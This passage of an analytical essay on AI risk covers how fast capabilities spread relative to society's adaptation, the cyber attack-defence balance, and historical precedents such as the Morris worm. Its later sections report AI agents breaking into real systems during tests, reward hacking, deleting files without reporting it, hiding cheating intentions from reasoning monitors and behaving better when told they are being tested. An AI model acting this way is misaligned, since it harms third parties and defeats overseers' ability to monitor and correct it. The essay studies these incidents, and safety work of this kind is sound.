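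Kapoor and Narayanan's position has a bigger problem under this model. They concede that attackers do not have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, but defenders often do. A hospital that takes years to approve a new tool will probably also take years to approve a new defence. So when the danger is misuse, much of the slowness they document belongs in *A*, where it lengthens people's exposure, rather than in *S*.

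The security researcher Joshua Saxe argues in *Exploits don't cause cyberattacks* that most attackers can already get what they want with fake emails, stolen passwords and known flaws. They have little reason to rush to AI tools that discover new flaws, so *S* is not zero even for criminals. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* likewise finds that AI's most urgent effect is to make existing kinds of attack faster, cheaper and more accessible.

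But cheaper attacks can also cross a threshold by making new targets profitable. Suppose an attack on a small firm costs $1,000 and brings in $300 on average. Criminals will leave the firm alone. If AI cuts the cost to $100, the firm becomes worth attacking, even though its defences and the method of attack haven't changed. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) makes this argument about organisations that have neglected security because they seemed unlikely to be attacked. Saxe's point gives some reassurance about sudden waves of sophisticated attacks, but little to a firm that has relied on being an unattractive target.

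### Whether AI can improve without the outside world

The forecast of a century of progress in a decade also assumes that AI can learn most of what it needs in a data centre. Tom Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that it can't, because getting good at a task takes practice and for most work there are no records for AI to practise on. More efficient learning does not help without those records. There is plenty of writing about how to win an election or negotiate with an armed group, but learning from it is like learning chess from commentary without seeing any games.

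Reed doubts that simulations can fill the gap, because much of the missing information is how customers, voters or enemies will act, and they reveal that only by acting. An isolated AI system would instead get better at its own tests. This is an example of Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. Reed points out that human maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that automatic graders accept on one well-known programming test.

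If Reed is right, companies will have to use AI throughout the economy before it becomes good at most things, and everyone else will have warning. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly compare AlphaZero, a game-playing program, with self-driving cars. AlphaZero taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took more than two decades because companies could not safely let them learn from millions of crashes.

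The AI Futures Project replies that a teenager learns to drive in a few months. It attributes the two decades to how inefficiently existing systems learn, and sees no reason to expect progress to stop at the human level. That answers the example of driving better than it answers Reed's complaint about data that nobody has. A better reply to Reed is that deployment need not be slow. ChatGPT was already having a few hundred million conversations a day when the AI Futures Project wrote its essay, though conversations are a limited record of most jobs.

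MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that experiments will slow progress, but they expect AI to compensate by designing better experiments, reanalysing old data and eventually running robots. They also argue that overall progress depends on the average across fields rather than the slowest one, so mathematics, computer science and simulation could supply a century's worth of progress even if drug trials took as long as ever. Later events fit the unevenness they predicted. By late 2026, AI had settled major open problems in mathematics and computer science, but the evidence that it helped in laboratories was much weaker.

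However, building a particular weapon requires every step to work, whatever the average speedup. An attacker who designs a pathogen in an hour still has to make it. Reed's bottleneck therefore matters most for weapons that people have to build and test. It is little reassurance about hacking, because Reed makes an exception for computer code. Reed's reason is that the text of a program is the program itself, so AI can practise on the real thing.

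### Defenders with the same tools

In hacking, much depends on whether defenders speed up too. Derek Thompson, summarising Narayanan and Kapoor, says new technologies normally bring races between attack and defence, such as locks against lockpicks and guns against armour. Automatic bug-finding is the most encouraging precedent, since it helped defenders more than attackers. Kapoor and Narayanan add in their Knight First Amendment Institute reply to Thompson that organisations working on defence paid for much of its development. Reverse engineering, which means working out how a finished program operates, was laborious manual work until new tools made it something many people could do. *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* compares AI with those tools.

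AI companies have also tried to give defenders a head start. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which R&D World described in May 2026, offers vetted defenders more capable models than the public gets, with closer monitoring.

But the same tool can help attackers more, because defenders must also test and install a repair after finding a flaw. Suppose attackers need 90 days to turn a flaw into a working attack. Defenders need 20 days to find the flaw and write a repair, and 40 more to test and install it, so they finish 30 days before the attackers. If AI makes every step except testing and installation ten times faster, attackers need 9 days and defenders need 42, which leaves the system exposed for 33 days.

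Better tools will not shorten those 40 days much if a hospital can't switch off a machine to update it. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, a 2026 policy paper, warns that attackers have stronger incentives to automate their work and fewer barriers to doing so. It also cites a British government assessment that AI's hacking abilities had been doubling every eight months but were now doubling every four. At the newer rate, those abilities would grow eightfold during a year-long upgrade, compared with nearly threefold at the older rate. That is why *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* argues that neglected organisations will need to fix flaws faster than today's best defenders do.

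Defenders gain most when they can use AI to find and fix flaws before they release a program, because users then don't have to install a patch. New software may therefore become safer while old equipment in schools and hospitals becomes more dangerous to use. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists forty-four ways AI could affect attack and defence, and finds the field too varied for a single answer about which side gains.

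### Dangerous discoveries

Hacking tools are a familiar danger, but Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, is more concerned with dangers that nobody has discovered yet. In his view, deep understanding of nature is dual use. Quantum mechanics helped produce semiconductors, much of modern medicine and nuclear weapons, and physicists could not have learned only the parts with beneficial uses. AI that greatly speeds up science would therefore reach dangerous findings sooner, whoever directs it. This is a worry about proliferation, because it would remain even if nobody lost control of an AI system.

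Nielsen most fears a "recipe for ruin", a cheap and simple method that would let a small group do catastrophic damage. No one knows of such a recipe, and he admits that it is hard to argue about one, because any danger a person can describe in detail today did not take superhuman intelligence to discover. He suspects that physicists and chemists take the possibility more seriously than economists do because their training gives them a stronger sense of how much power in the physical world may still be undiscovered. He may be right, but a difference in intuition is weak evidence about whether such a recipe exists.

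Faster discovery gives people less time to notice a warning and act on it, but it does not by itself make a dangerous recipe more likely. Suppose that each major discovery has a one in 1,000 chance of producing such a recipe. The chance that 100 discoveries produce at least one is then about 10 per cent, whether they take a hundred years or ten.

Researchers had enough time to respond to the possible danger of mirror bacteria. These hypothetical organisms would be built from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary life, and some scientists believe that immune systems would fail to recognise them. Researchers had been pursuing some of the basic elements out of curiosity, but many of them published a warning and gave up the work before anyone had made such an organism. If AI had reduced decades of research to a few months, they might not have had time to persuade one another.

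The order of discoveries matters too. Nielsen points out that long-range missiles would have posed a different danger if somebody had developed an effective shield before many countries deployed them. Faster science could also produce defences sooner, and MacAskill and Moorhouse want governments to prepare some now, including stocks of protective equipment and ultraviolet lighting that disinfects indoor air. But people have to manufacture and install these things, whereas a recipe can spread as soon as somebody writes it down. Nielsen's argument is therefore strongest when combined with the model, because alone it shows that dangers would come sooner, but not that society would be less able to deal with them.

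### What crossing the threshold would change

If the argument from speed succeeds, it establishes a threshold difference in Adler's sense. The most important critical value is the speed at which a capability takes less time to spread than the part of adaptation that nothing can shorten. If the capability spreads more slowly, a government can do more of what it already does, such as hiring inspectors, passing laws sooner and helping hospitals install repairs. If it spreads faster, no reaction can be quick enough, just as better guns and fighters could no longer save cities from atomic bombs. The only options left are to slow the spread or to start adapting before it begins.

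With the numbers in the last row of the table, society would have to start adapting 1.3 years early to avoid any exposure. That is difficult when even AI developers don't know which abilities their next model will have. Slowing the spread also has a drawback. Narayanan, in slides on his Knight First Amendment Institute essay, warns that nonproliferation makes shocks "much more sudden when they do occur". In the model, a delay helps if people use it to adapt. If they instead wait until the capability has spread, they are exposed for the whole of *A*.

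Nobody has measured *S* and *A* for society as a whole, and there is no reason to expect every field to cross the threshold at the same time. Some software has probably crossed it already. GLM-5.3 turned published Firefox fixes into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, so reading security bulletins faster would not have protected them. Biological weapons probably have not crossed it, judging from the laboratory trial, although that evidence concerns models from 2025.

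Financial markets crossed a similar threshold before modern AI. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American markets lost more than a trillion dollars in 36 minutes. High-speed automated trading probably played a part, and the crash happened too fast for any committee to meet. Regulators responded with new circuit breakers for sharp price moves. Narayanan and Kapoor reasonably cite this as an example of regulation adapting to new uses of automation. It also supports the argument from speed, because regulators had to replace a human decision during the emergency with a rule written beforehand. They had a chance to learn from the crash because prices recovered most of their losses the same day.

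## Technology that acts after release: worms, pathogens and AI agents

A stock exchange can install a circuit breaker because trades pass through computers that it controls. The argument from agency concerns technology that its owner can't halt so easily, because it has spread out of reach or because it works against the attempt. Whether AI is the first such technology depends on what "loss of control" means, and people use the phrase for at least four things:

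| What happens | Example | What usually helps |
|---|---|---|
| A tool fails | A boiler bursts | Repairs and better design |
| Someone misuses a tool | A rival navy cuts submarine propellers on imported mills | Restricting access, defence, punishment |
| Something spreads without an aim | An influenza virus escapes from a laboratory | Protecting whatever it could reach next |
| Something pursues an aim against correction | A ruler's guards seize the palace | Vetting them, and limiting what any of them can do |

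The best precedents for technology that kept spreading after its maker wanted it to stop are a computer program and a virus. Iron working and CAD/CAM software provide examples only of failure and misuse. Misuse is hardly a loss of control in the strict sense, because somebody is still directing the tool, and the remedies for misuse are mostly nonproliferation measures. A nuclear chain reaction comes closer to spreading by itself, but it cannot spread beyond its fuel.

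### A worm and a virus

On 2 November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from computer to computer over a network. According to the appeals court that upheld his conviction in 1991, he wanted to show how poor network security was. The worm deleted no files, and he meant it to use so little computing time that nobody would notice it.

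Each new copy of the worm checked whether the machine already had one, to avoid overloading it. An administrator could have kept the worm out by making the machine always report that a copy was present, so Morris programmed the worm to ignore that report one time in seven. He underestimated how often the worm would reach machines it had already infected. A machine reached 70 times would end up with about ten extra copies, and many computers slowed severely or crashed.

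Nobody counted the infected machines, and the usual figure of 6,000 comes from a guess that the worm had reached a tenth of about 60,000 connected computers. When Morris realised how fast it was spreading, he and a friend at Harvard sent out anonymous instructions for killing it, but the network was so clogged that the message arrived too late to help. Programmers at Berkeley, MIT and elsewhere analysed the worm and circulated repairs, while many administrators unplugged their machines. The network was mostly back to normal within a few days.

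An influenza strain that reappeared in 1977 lasted much longer. It was an H1N1 virus, a type that had disappeared from people in 1957, and it spread worldwide from northern China and the Soviet Union. Geneticists found that it closely matched strains from about 1950. Influenza viruses change constantly as they pass from person to person, and this one would have looked quite different after circulating unnoticed for 27 years, so somebody had most likely kept it in a freezer. Rozo and Gronvall (2015), in *The Reemergent 1977 H1N1 Strain and the Gain-of-Function Debate*, think a vaccine trial that went wrong is a more probable source than a laboratory accident, though nobody has proved either.

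The strain mainly made people under about 26 ill, because older people had been exposed to related strains before 1957. Whoever released it had no way to recall it. Its descendants circulated until 2009, when a different H1N1 strain replaced them.

Worms and viruses spread like a nuclear chain reaction. An outbreak grows while each copy makes more than one new copy on average and dies out when each makes fewer, so it can be stopped without finding every copy. Programmers got the Morris worm below that threshold within days in 1988 by closing the flaws it used. Nobody could do the same to the flu virus that spread in 1977, because that would have meant making people immune across a population of four billion.

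So AI would not be the first technology to keep acting after its maker wanted it to stop. But neither the worm nor the virus had an aim. Once programmers closed the routes Morris had given the worm, it could not look for another. Influenza viruses do change, because some random mutations spread better than others, but a virus cannot find out what health authorities are planning and adjust to it.

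### Wiener's warning

The mathematician Norbert Wiener considered machines that have aims in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). He knew of a program that had learned to beat its author, Arthur Samuel, at draughts, so he did not think that people could always foresee what a learning machine would do. They might also be too slow to stop it, like a driver who sees a wall too late to brake. If people can't interrupt a machine, he wrote, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

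Wiener combined the two replies to the argument from continuity. Speed takes away the chance to correct a machine, and this matters more when the machine has an aim, because it will use all its ability to reach the wrong result. His evidence in 1960 was little more than board games, but there is now direct evidence from AI agents.

### What AI agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that an agent in a cybersecurity test had escaped its test environment instead of working on the problem. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that, over five days, the agent broke into outside computers and then into Hugging Face, apparently looking for the test answers. About a week later, Anthropic said that Mythos 5 and other models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during its own tests. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026),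 a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet.

Anthropic had found a fourth incident by the time it published a full assessment in September. In all four, the task was to retrieve hidden data from a fictional target, and the model was told that it had no internet access. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared the fictional target's name. An internal research model stopped when it identified its targets as real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's later reruns. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying to abandon the task and finding no way to do so.

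Anthropic was most worried by Mythos 5, which wrote repeatedly that it was in a simulation, despite considerable evidence to the contrary, and went on to enter a real security company's database. Researchers reran the model from selected points in its run, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. It then acknowledged more often that it might harm someone, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Copies that saw the same evidence without the preceding work were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. Anthropic calls this "biased reasoning", because the model tended to interpret the evidence in ways that justified continuing. In July the company had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but it now thinks it relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

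A test of Mythos 5 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had a similar outcome. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. Testers had switched off its safeguards against hacking and deliberately allowed internet access, as AISI usually did at the time.

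On 9 October, Anthropic described some milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude models had worked around restrictions or taken actions they shouldn't have on real websites, including some belonging to American federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic judged the effects minimal.

In one of these cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about an unsolved murder. The model's task was to think up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, one of which had a police form. Its instructions ruled out logging in, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but not submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). The police system marked the tip as spam, and nobody investigated it. The police called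 the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", and Anthropic switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. The false tip looks more like a tool failure than resistance to correction, since the model stayed within badly drafted rules.

Agents have also acted oddly in groups. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OpenAI confirmed in September that a swarm of its agents had taken over a little-known German wiki and used it as a message board.

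The European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to a Bloomberg report summarised in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026). The investigations could open in December or slip to January, though officially the Commission has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its yearly sales. The EU's AI Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during tests, so the companies may argue that the law doesn't apply. That exemption makes less sense for an agent that can reach other people's computers during a test than for a technology that does nothing outside the laboratory until somebody sells it.

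### How often agents cheat

Companies disclose incidents because they are unusual, so a list of them doesn't show how often agents ignore limits. The security company Gray Swan has measured reward hacking, a milder form of the same behaviour in which an agent cheats to complete a task. In one of its tests, an agent asked to free up space in shared file storage deleted a file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting the deletion (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

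Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* averages each model's results over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8 per cent of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0 per cent. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) puts the rate at 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, the highest of the 20 models. It also cites an Anthropic study from August, which found that models trained in ways that taught them to cheat later misbehaved more seriously.

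One encouraging result is that GPT-6.2 Astra, which is among the most capable models, cheated the least, so more capable models don't necessarily cheat more. Narayanan and Kapoor would expect this, since they regard deceptive behaviour as an engineering problem.

But a test may understate how often a model cheats. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one sentence to a task, telling the model that it was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34 to 7 per cent, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57 to 53. The experiment took a couple of days, and peralice calls it tentative. If the result holds up, a low score could mean either that a model generally behaves well or that it does so only when it knows it is being tested. Automated checks also miss some cheating, so UK AISI treats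 its own counts as lower bounds.

Training can also make cheating harder to see. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model when its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. The model still cheated often, but it learned to hide the intention, so someone who read only the reasoning would have thought it was cheating less.

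Cheating can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which more than 20,000 agents were told that work would be accepted if it passed the visible tests. A third of them cheated in the first round, before they could see any teammate's work. Of those that then saw a teammate cheat successfully, 94 per cent cheated too. When an AI reviewer rejected the teammate's cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the others.

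The instruction practically invited cheating, so these rates are weak evidence about ordinary work. The spread is more important, because the behaviour moves like an outbreak among agents that are pursuing goals. A worm carries the same instructions to every machine, whereas an agent that has seen a trick can apply the idea to a different problem. Among agents that had earlier seen a cheat accepted, 70 per cent cheated again on a new task, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record.

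### How far this is from a lasting loss of control

An AI system could escape its developers for good only if it had an aim that conflicted with theirs, could keep running on computers they could not reach, and could survive a determined search. The incidents of 2026 provide evidence about each of these conditions.

There is little evidence that AI agents have aims that conflict with people's. In the four incidents it assessed, Anthropic found no goal beyond the assigned task, no coordination between agents and no attempt to evade oversight. Mythos 5 pursued a task that people had given it, with too little regard for the effects on others, and nobody was trying to stop it. Researchers have seen behaviour closer to resistance in invented scenarios. Anthropic calls it "agentic misalignment" when a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions, for example to protect another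 model. In earlier experiments, leading models took harmful actions in scenarios that involved blackmail and corporate espionage, though Anthropic reports substantial progress on the blackmail tests since then.

The incidents provide stronger evidence that agents can reach external computers. But entering a computer is much easier than staying in it while its owner, the developer and perhaps the police look for the intruder. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, which predates the July disclosures, includes 25 cases in which an agent overstepped its limits and deceived someone. In five of them, the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. None of the agents effectively disabled monitoring or erased the evidence from its logs, and METR thought they were well short, in their observed abilities, of surviving a serious effort to shut them down. Models have improved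 since, but none of the later disclosures describes an agent that its developer tried and failed to stop.

Detection is the weaker part of this record, and the ability to stop an agent is of limited use when no one knows it needs stopping. Anthropic's fourth incident dated from January, but the company didn't find it until August. The company eventually searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious.

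Better precautions would have prevented much of this. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, the company found no case in which a model broke out to external systems when the evaluation ran inside Anthropic's own containment software. It also found that Fable 5's hacking safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it disclosed in July. But a monitoring system that read the models' reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's insistence that everything was simulated misled the monitor too.

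### Four views of how to keep control

Narayanan and Kapoor expect ordinary security practice, such as audits and limited access, to be enough. They see many methods between locking an AI system away and having a person approve each step, including monitors that alert a person when the system behaves unexpectedly. They are wary of relying on a model's judgement, partly because it would need a lot of private information about its users to judge well, and giving it that information creates a new risk.

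The incidents mostly support this advice, since proper isolation would have prevented the ones that Anthropic disclosed in July. They fit less well with the accompanying prediction that organisations will not trust a system until it has proved itself where little is at stake. The AI Futures Project cites the chatbot Grok, which declared itself "MechaHitler" in 2025 after its developer released an untested update. The company briefly took it down, then restored it, and millions of people went on using it.

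The engineer Eric Drexler would avoid creating machines with lasting aims. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), he argued that very capable AI could take the form of many services, each performing a limited task with limited time and resources. One service might propose designs for a bridge, another might test them, and people would choose. AI could even automate AI research, with separate services for suggesting, building and checking improvements. A translation service has no reason to resist being switched off, because its job ends when the text is finished.

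Customers may not want to stop there, because a person who has to approve each step loses much of the time that AI could save. That is why companies now sell agents that work unattended. In the 2026 incidents, the models that broke into outside systems had limited tasks and, as far as Anthropic could tell, no aims beyond them, but they were willing to use harmful means. A limited task is therefore safe only if its owner also restricts how the system may carry it out. Vaid's experiments suggest that checking each service alone isn't enough either, because agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat.

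Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, compares an advanced model with a powerful insider. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that he wants companies to treat models as they would anyone with extensive access who might make a mistake or come under an outsider's influence. He also wants an authorised person to be able to stop a model mid-task at any time. His view goes further than Narayanan and Kapoor's because it assumes that the risk may come from the system the company uses to do the work.

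The AI Futures Project agrees that such controls are valuable while AI is roughly as capable as people. In its own scenario, even a mediocre control system gives humanity some extra time. But it expects the controls to fail once AI is far more capable. It cites a joke by the computer scientist James Mickens, who divided all security threats into Mossad, the Israeli intelligence service, which nothing can stop, and everyone else, against whom a good password is enough. Intelligence agencies try to make sure that their own officers are not working for the enemy, however good their computer security is. By analogy, the group argues, developers must build AI systems that do not have the goal of defeating them, because they would have no hope of stopping a much more capable system that did.

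Much of this disagreement is about how capable AI will become. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it will surpass people by so much, and the AI Futures Project accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor's methods might work indefinitely if they are right. The comparison with espionage also supports both sides. Agencies vet their officers, but vetting sometimes fails, so they also restrict what each officer can see and investigate leaks. Developers who cannot be certain that a model is aligned have the same reason to keep their controls.

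### People as the precedent

Nadella and the AI Futures Project both compared AI with people, and history supports the comparison. Throughout history, employees, soldiers and officials have pursued aims against the people who relied on them, which no forge or milling machine has done to its owner. Samuel Slater took his employer's methods to a rival country. In AD 193 the Praetorian Guard killed the Roman emperor it was meant to protect and auctioned the throne. In 1250 the Mamluks, soldiers whom Egypt's previous sultan had bought as slaves, killed his son and successor, and Mamluks then ruled Egypt for more than 250 years.

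Organisations can also escape their founders' control. An army or a company can develop interests of its own and keep pursuing them after its founders are gone. Governments and firms have developed ways to deal with this, including background checks, fixed terms of office, outside auditors and two-person rules like those for nuclear weapons.

If people are the right precedent, AI agents are a new kind of problem for technology policy but a familiar one for anyone who delegates power. Some of the new methods governments need may already exist in personnel management and military discipline rather than in export control. These methods would need adapting, because AI agents differ from people in ways that make them easier to control in some respects and harder in others.

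Developers can investigate a model in some ways that an employer can't investigate a clerk under suspicion. Anthropic could rerun Mythos 5 from a chosen moment with different evidence, show the same evidence to fresh copies and examine the model's internal activity for signs that it didn't match what the model said. A developer can also retrain a model, but this is an imperfect remedy. In a replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 still took severely harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The replication was a simulation, so Anthropic is cautious about how far the result applies to real systems.

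The methods that work on people depend on diversity, deterrence and time, and AI weakens all three. People can't be copied, which makes them easier to check against each other. Suppose a guard has a 1 per cent chance of approving something disastrous. If a second guard must also approve it and makes independent mistakes, the chance falls to 0.01 per cent. If both guards are copies of one AI model and make the same mistakes, it stays at 1 per cent. An AI agent also doesn't fear prison, and it may finish acting before a supervisor can read its log.

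### More holders, more chances to lose control

Loss of control and proliferation can occur separately, but the spread of a model can make a loss of control more likely. If each organisation holding a powerful model has some chance of a serious escape each year, independent of the others, the chance of at least one escape rises with the number of holders. Nobody knows how large the chance is for each holder.

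The chance is about 5 per cent a year with 5 holders and about 39 per cent with 50, even if no holder becomes more careless. To keep the total at 5 per cent, each of the 50 would have to cut its chance to 0.1 per cent a year. Over ten years, the total reaches about 39 per cent with 5 holders and more than 99 per cent with 50.

Real holders would not be equally careful. In Gray Swan's tests, the open-weight models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most often. This suggests that the models likely to have the most holders are not the best behaved, although a cheating rate doesn't measure how often a model would escape. If the first 5 holders each had a 1 per cent chance of an escape per year and the next 45 each had a 3 per cent chance, the chance of at least one escape would be about 76 per cent a year.

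Their failures would also not be independent. If all 50 ran the same model and it failed everywhere under the same conditions, the yearly chance of an escape would still be only 1 per cent, but any failure would produce 50 escapes at once. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this danger in a concentrated market. Using a variety of models makes a small escape more likely but a simultaneous one less likely.

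Wider access to a technology may also limit the damage. In 1988 several groups of programmers studied the Morris worm at the same time, and no single laboratory had to find the fix. Narayanan and Kapoor can reasonably expect widely available AI to help people notice and contain an escaped agent. The AI Futures Project replies that this works only if the defenders' AI systems are aligned. In its worst scenario, American and Chinese AI systems that are supposed to defend against each other make a deal instead.

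A loss of control could also cause proliferation. If an escaped system copied its parameters to other computers, no organisation would be responsible for those copies. Even without an escape, a fault becomes harder to correct as a model spreads. In June 2026 Anthropic could withdraw Fable 5 from all its customers. If someone found a dangerous fault in the open-weight GLM-5.2, Z.ai could publish a warning and a corrected version, but each person who had downloaded the original would choose whether to replace it.
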